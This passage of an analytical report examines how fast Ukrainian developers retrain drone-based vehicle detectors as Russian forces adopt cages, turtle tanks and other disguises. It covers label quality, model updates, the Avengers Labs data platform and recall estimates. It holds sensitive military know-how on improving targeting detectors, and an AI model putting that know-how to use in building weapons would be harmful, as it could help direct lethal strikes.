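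Developers also need a test set of ordinary vehicles to check for forgetting, preferably from a different season or sector. In the landmine study, the five YOLOv8 models trained on corrected labels averaged 87.5 on Italian test footage and 42.9 on American footage. Both test sets came from separate videos and had corrected labels, so the difference reflects the changed conditions much more than leakage or labelling mistakes. Bigger models did not consistently perform better under the changed conditions, but RF-DETR-Large, which has a different design, fell only from 88.0 to 79.9. However, it processed 22 pictures a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with more than 600 for the smallest YOLOv8.

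These results should not be applied directly to Russian vehicles. A ground robot filmed stationary mines of only two types. Mostly the scenery and the camera's view changed, whereas a cage or shell changes the vehicle itself. Some American mines also differed in size and colour, and the study cannot separate these effects. Nobody was altering the mines in response to the detector. The original labels were also unusually poor, so a military team with better labels would gain less from correcting them.

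### Sending out the new version

The size of the model file is rarely an obstacle to an update. The smallest YOLOv8 has about three million weights, which take up about six megabytes at two bytes each. Copying the file to a server may take minutes, but someone has to install it on each drone already boxed near the front.

The confidence threshold may have to change too. After fine-tuning, a score of 0.5 may not correspond to the same precision as before, so a unit that keeps its old setting could get more false alarms or miss more real tanks. Lekhak and colleagues set the threshold separately for each detector, using Italian footage reserved for this purpose.

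Developers also need to know which version of the detector each drone is running. If half the drones still have the old version, reports of missed turtle tanks will keep arriving after the update, and the developers may spend another week collecting pictures for a problem they have already fixed.

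## How quickly Ukrainian developers adapted

No Ukrainian developer or official seems to have said publicly how long it took to retrain a detector for cages, turtle tanks, motorcycles or any other improvised vehicle. The nearest figure is for Zvook, a network of microphones that covers some 20,000 square kilometres of Ukraine and identifies drones and missiles by their noise. When a new type of drone appears, Zvook's team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train the model, according to CSIS, and then updates all the stations remotely.

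A vehicle detector would probably take longer. Zvook's microphones record continuously, and drones of one type should sound much alike. Turtle tanks differ from one another, and someone has to find them in the video and draw boxes around them. The week also covers only data collection, and CSIS gives no time for the training or the remote update.

The lack of a figure does not mean that developers were slow, because Russian crews could use a published retraining time to estimate roughly how long a new disguise might last. Maksym Korzhenevskyi led the group that created Avengers, the defence ministry's recognition platform. In *We did something we never dreamed of in 2022*, a 2025 article on the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, he said that some models built with it were "perhaps the best in the world", but he would not discuss other military AI projects because the enemy was watching closely.

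### Claims of regular updates, 2023 to 2026

Several developers and officials have said they keep their models up to date. None of the statements described here includes how long an update took or model scores from before and after one, so they are better evidence that updates happen than of how fast.

The earliest example comes from Saker, a company founded in 2021 to make affordable AI for small businesses, including vision systems for drones that protect crops. After the full-scale invasion, it turned to software that helps drone operators spot vehicles hidden by vegetation or camouflage. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones* cites an October 2023 Forbes report by David Hambling that the Saker Scout drone could identify up to 64 types of Russian military object. Saker updates the software on demand to detect new objects or types of vehicle, according to Curto News' *Ukraine's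 AI Drones Seek and Attack Without Human Supervision*, a second-hand summary written partly by a language model.

"On demand" could mean three days or three months. The claim also dates from about six months before the first turtle tank appeared, so it cannot show how Saker handled one. The list of 64 may distinguish many standard models of tank and troop carrier without including any improvised ones. Few drones may have depended on the list to choose their own targets, since The Decoder reported that Saker was testing its autonomous mode only on a "small scale".

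In September 2024, Ukraine's defence ministry made a similar claim about Avengers. The platform analyses video inside DELTA, the military's digital battlefield-tracking system, which soldiers can open on a phone, tablet or laptop, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine’s Defence Tech Ecosystem*. The ministry said in *Kateryna Chernohorenko*, a press release named after the deputy minister it quotes, that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week. It added that its innovation centre was still training the model on new data, which improved detection of tanks camouflaged in forests and infantry fighting vehicles on dirt roads. Portfolio's *Megkeseríti az oroszok életét Ukrajna új játékszere* (2024), a Hungarian report on the statement, also mentions vehicles that are partly covered or blend into the background.

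These are mostly ordinary vehicles in difficult surroundings. The ministry did not mention cages, shells or motorcycles. Its weekly count also does not measure the detector's accuracy, because it would rise if more drones flew, several drones filmed the same tank, or the detector raised more false alarms.

In November 2024, ZIR System was still improving its kit's accuracy before seeking formal approval for military purchase. Euromaidan Press reported that the kit recognised seven types of target, although its list has eight if cars and minivans count separately. CSIS later listed the same eight. The company may have retrained the model many times between the two reports with better pictures of the same classes, but there is no sign that it added a motorcycle class.

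The Ukrainian-Estonian company Farsight Vision added object classes to its recognition model in spring 2026. The earlier model mainly recognised heavy equipment and medium-sized objects, while the new one detects more than 30 types of object, including wheel tracks, narrow paths, wires, poles and the antennas of jamming equipment, according to Militarnyi's *Tracks and EW* (2026). The software at first worked on orthophotos (aerial photographs corrected to match the geometry of a map), and the company planned to add ordinary photographs from 15 May.

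The update could help to find improvised vehicles, although none of the examples is one. A cage or a coat of paint does not change the tracks a truck leaves in mud, so a model that recognises tracks does not need retraining for each new disguise, though civilian cars leave tracks too. Farsight Vision claims better accuracy in difficult conditions. It also invited users to suggest more types of object, so soldiers can report what the model lacks.

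The most direct claim about disguises came in June 2026, when RFE/RL asked Brave1 about the striped trucks. Brave1's spokesperson replied that Russian forces were "continuously testing new camouflage, and we are continuously adapting too", but declined to give specifics. "Adapting" could mean retraining a detector, or it could mean that operators were watching the video more closely.

The often-repeated figure of 2.2 seconds, which appears in the headline of UNITED24 Media's article on Ukraine's battlefield AI, refers to how quickly the software detects Russian equipment. It does not measure how quickly developers adapted the software to new vehicle modifications. A model can be that fast even if it was trained on tanks as they looked a year earlier.

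### Avengers Labs and the 70% claim

In August 2026, the defence ministry announced that it had opened the data behind Avengers to Ukrainian defence companies through a platform called Avengers Labs. The platform holds 5 million annotated frames, according to the ministry's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Most come from DELTA, and the ministry keeps adding more.

Some reports mistakenly call the frames videos, including Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, though its text correctly refers to frames. At 25 frames a second, 5 million consecutive frames would last about 56 hours. The ministry's frames presumably come from many separate clips, which makes them far more varied than 56 hours of continuous footage, but the ministry has not said how many clips it used or how many vehicles they show.

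The ministry claims that a system trained on this data detects 70% of all enemy targets in real time. The system processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry does not explain how it arrived at the 70%.

Nobody has a list of all the Russian targets that Ukrainian drones fly over, so the ministry presumably tested the detector on footage that people had already labelled. If so, the calculation leaves out any targets the labellers missed. For example, if people label 90 of the 100 vehicles in a set of videos and the detector finds 63 of those 90, its measured recall is 70%. If it finds only two of the ten vehicles that people missed, its true recall is 65%.

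The unit of counting matters even more. A detector might find 70% of the targets in single frames, or it might find 70% of targets at least once while they are in view. The second is much easier. If a detector has only a 10% chance of recognising a vehicle each time it looks, and it gets 12 independent looks, it will recognise the vehicle at least once 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, of the time. (Neighbouring frames are so similar that they hardly count as independent looks, but a drone circling a vehicle for several minutes could provide 12.)

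The main problem for improvised vehicles is that the ministry gives no breakdown by type. In the invented example below, two detectors have the same overall recall, but one finds more than half of the light vehicles and the other finds about one in seven.

| Type of target | Share of all targets | Recall, detector A | Recall, detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour and artillery | 30% | 80% | 90% |
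| Infantry | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Cars, motorcycles and buggies | 20% | 55% | 15% |
| All targets | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The ministry names tanks, artillery, air defence systems, infantry and aerial targets such as Shahed drones as targets in the data. The list omits cars and motorcycles, but it is clearly incomplete. It also omits trucks, although Fakti.bg, relaying a New York Times report, mentions footage of them in the dark, and infantry fighting vehicles, which the ministry mentioned in a 2024 statement. The list therefore does not show whether the data contains thousands of motorcycles or hardly any.

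The ministry had already given a figure of about 70% in 2025. If each figure was current when published and both were measured in the same way, more than a year of new data did not raise overall recall. The ministry may have needed regular retraining just to stay at 70%, because Russian vehicles became harder to recognise and infantry became a more important target. Or it may have reused an old figure in a press release. Scores on both a fixed set of 2024 footage and recent footage would help to distinguish these explanations, but the ministry has published neither.

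According to Fakti.bg, the head of a company that trained a combat model on the platform put the model's rate of false signals during training below 5%. 24tv.ua's *Понад 5 мільйонів бойових відео для навчання ШІ* gives the same figure for models in the platform's training environment generally. The figure does not cover the whole Avengers system.

If this means fewer than 5% of the model's reports are false, its precision is above 0.95, which is excellent. If it means the model raises a false alarm on fewer than 5% of empty frames, it could be nearly useless for searching. When one frame in 100 shows a target, a model with a recall of 0.70 would average 0.7 correct reports and up to five false ones per 100 frames, for a precision of about 0.12.

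Avengers Labs could make later updates faster, because companies no longer have to build their own datasets from scratch. The government adopted the rules for access in March 2026. That month, the then defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced that Ukrainian and allied companies would be able to train models on the military's video, as DroneXL reported. The ministry did not announce the first company licences until 10 August, and the UK signed an access agreement two weeks later, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. By November, about 30 Ukrainian companies were using the platform, and up to 12 British ones were due to follow. CSIS had earlier described a smaller version, in which vetted developers trained models on selected parts of the ministry's data.

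### Footage, labels and secrecy

Ukraine has far more drone video than anyone can label. OCHI, a non-profit system that collects feeds from more than 15,000 drone crews, had stored 2 million hours of video by late 2024, according to *Ukraine collects vast war data trove to train AI models*, a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. That averages about 2,000 hours a day over the roughly 1,000 days since the full-scale invasion, enough to occupy 250 people watching for eight hours a day. OCHI's founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev, called the archive "food for the AI", but he was describing its potential and did not report that anyone had retrained a detector with it.

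The video is also often poor. Kate Bondar of CSIS told the Kyiv Independent that much of it comes from "mostly analog, cheap cameras", according to DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality*. A tank may still be recognizable in such footage, but a motorcycle 28 pixels long may not, so probably only a small part of the total footage would help with light vehicles.

Some footage never reaches developers. In LB.ua's June 2026 interview *The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy*, the journalist told Danylo Tsvyok, who runs the defence ministry's AI centre, A1, that manufacturers often complain that soldiers hesitate to share data because they are unsure whether they are allowed to. Tsvyok replied that the law regulates this and that soldiers who act within their duties and access rights have nothing to worry about. That may be legally correct, but a drone crew that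 has filmed an odd-looking tank still has to know the rules, and if it doesn't share the clip, developers may wait weeks for another.

Tsvyok named two main official sources of data for companies, Avengers and the Brave1 Dataroom, where developers can train and test models. There are also commercial sources. In June 2026, the US company Enabled Intelligence released more than half a million hours of Ukrainian drone footage, Kyiv Post reported. The company claims that buying pre-labelled footage shortens training considerably, according to Mediafax's *Peste o jumătate de milion de ore de înregistrări*. This should help a developer build a first detector, but it helps much less with a new disguise, because an archive can only contain vehicles that existed at the time of filming.

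Labelling 5 million frames by drawing boxes on them would take almost 42,000 hours at 30 seconds a frame, or about 21 years for one person working 2,000 hours a year. The ministry's team sped this up by building models that assist the annotators. These models save the most time on vehicle types that were in their training data. They may draw no box around a turtle tank, and a tired annotator who has just accepted 200 correct suggestions may not notice.

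Companies train their models in a closed environment, where their engineers cannot download the raw footage or open the source files directly. This secrecy protects the data but can slow the engineers down. If a company's detector keeps missing turtle tanks, its engineers may be unable to check whether the archive contains any or whether someone labelled them as sheds. In the landmine study, the researchers found the bad labels by looking at every picture, but a company in the closed environment has to ask the ministry to do this.

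Competition between firms adds to the delay. More than 100 Ukrainian companies work on drone guidance, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. If drones film 20 different turtle tanks in a month and five companies each get footage of four, none has much to train on, although their combined footage would be enough for a reasonable start. Avengers Labs can solve this if new footage reaches it quickly, because every company can then use the same labels. The companies get the data free and must license the resulting software to the army, but the reported terms include nothing about sharing their own footage with competitors.

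Simulation can help avoid some of these obstacles. The Ukrainian firm Twist Robotics first trains its models on photorealistic scenes from its own simulator, Obriy, then refines them on real drones. The team could build a turtle tank in the simulator from a single clear photograph, without waiting for anyone to release footage. The earlier experiments with artificial images suggest that this would help most when real images are very scarce, but would not replace them.

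### Small chips, many drones and lost trust

The computers on small drones both help and hinder updates. A detector has to run on a chip light enough for the drone to carry and cheap enough to lose. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs around $50 to $100, including the camera. Models that fit on such hardware are small, and CSIS reports that this lets Ukrainian firms update and retrain them quickly.

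The drawback of small models is their number. The ministry's team found that several small models, each specialised in footage from a particular kind of drone or satellite, were more accurate than one large model. Twist Robotics also customises its software for specific drones. If a new vehicle requires updating ten models and each takes half a day to test, testing alone takes five days unless the developer can test them in parallel. One large model would need only one round of testing. Better chips could reduce the number of separate models, and one of the first two projects under the British agreement is to develop low-power AI microchips for drones.

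How an updated model reaches its users depends on where it runs. The version of Avengers inside DELTA analyses video streams centrally, so the ministry can in principle replace it once for everyone. A model that runs on attack drones has to be installed on each drone separately. According to 24tv.ua, developers load a verified model into the drone's onboard computer, and the operator then picks a type of target, such as armour or personnel, on a simple panel.

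Attack drones usually fly only once, which helps a little because new drones can arrive with the new recognition model. But a unit that uses ten drones a day and has 300 in storage will take a month to use up the old ones unless someone unpacks and updates them. Fitting the ZIR kit to a new type of drone also takes from several weeks to a month, but this is mostly hardware work, so a software update for an existing drone need not take that long.

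Updates also don't help if soldiers have stopped using the software. Viktor Sakharchuk, the head of Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukraine first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024, and that interest had fallen sharply by June. He blamed a company that sold cheap do-it-yourself kits without training. Sakharchuk sells a competing product, so he has a reason to blame rivals, but other people in the article describe the same disappointment. Some units had paid for the upgrades themselves and did not want to pay again.

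Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in Ukraine's Khartiia Brigade, said trees confused the targeting software and that it could mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning. A unit with that experience is unlikely to hurry to install the next version and will not send the developer many examples of what the old version missed.

Some units move much faster. Tsvyok said many of those working with A1 have their own research and development teams, which speeds up the introduction of new tools. DroneXL writes more generally that Ukrainian engineers "test, fail, adapt, and deploy within weeks". This is plausible for drones as a whole, but the article gives no example of a detector being retrained for a new kind of vehicle. Tsvyok said in June that his centre was still working out with the units how to measure what AI contributes.

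### The cost of a late update

A simple calculation shows how much the missing number matters. Suppose that Russian vehicles adopt a new look every 60 days. A detector finds 30% of them before its developers update it and 80% afterwards. If the update takes *U* days, average recall over the 60 days is

(*U* × 0.30 + (60 − *U*) × 0.80) / 60

The average is 0.68 with a 14-day delay and 0.43 with a 45-day delay. Each extra day lowers it by a little less than one percentage point.

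The example exaggerates the problem by assuming every vehicle changes on the same day. In the last column of the table below, the new look spreads steadily from none of the vehicles to all of them over the 60 days, and the detector finds 80% of those that still have the old look.

| Delay before the update | Average recall if all vehicles change at once | Average recall if the change spreads over 60 days |
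|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 14 days | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 30 days | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 45 days | 0.43 | 0.66 |

When a new look spreads gradually, updating the model two weeks late lowers its performance by only about one percentage point, because fewer than a quarter of the vehicles have the new look by day 14, and most of the loss comes later. However, slow spread also gives developers few examples in the first two weeks, so they may be unable to update the model that soon.

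The time between changes in the vehicles' appearance varied widely. Roof cages took about two years to become a factory standard after they were first photographed. The second version of the turtle tank appeared about a week after the first, and a third followed less than three weeks later. Even Zvook's one-week collection time would barely have kept up with that pace. But the changes affected individual tanks, and a detector trained on the first two versions might have recognised the third.

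An average over 60 days can also hide poor early recall. If Russian commanders save a new type of vehicle for one large assault, and half of the vehicles they send in those 60 days appear in the first 14, a 14-day delay gives a recall of 0.55 instead of 0.68. The developers would have met their deadline, but their update would have come too late for most of the assault.

Uneven distribution of a new model has a similar effect. If half the drones get it after 14 days and the other half after 45, average recall across all of them is 0.55. The developers might record this as a two-week update because they released the model after two weeks.

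Releasing a rough version early can reduce the loss. If a model trained on the first few examples raises recall to 0.60 on day 14, and a better one raises it to 0.80 on day 45, average recall is 0.58, compared with 0.43 if everyone waits for the better one. The early version is probably worth having for alerts on reconnaissance video, where a person can dismiss a mistake. The decision is harder for attack drones, because soldiers could give up on the software before the better version arrives if the rough one steers drones into puddles.
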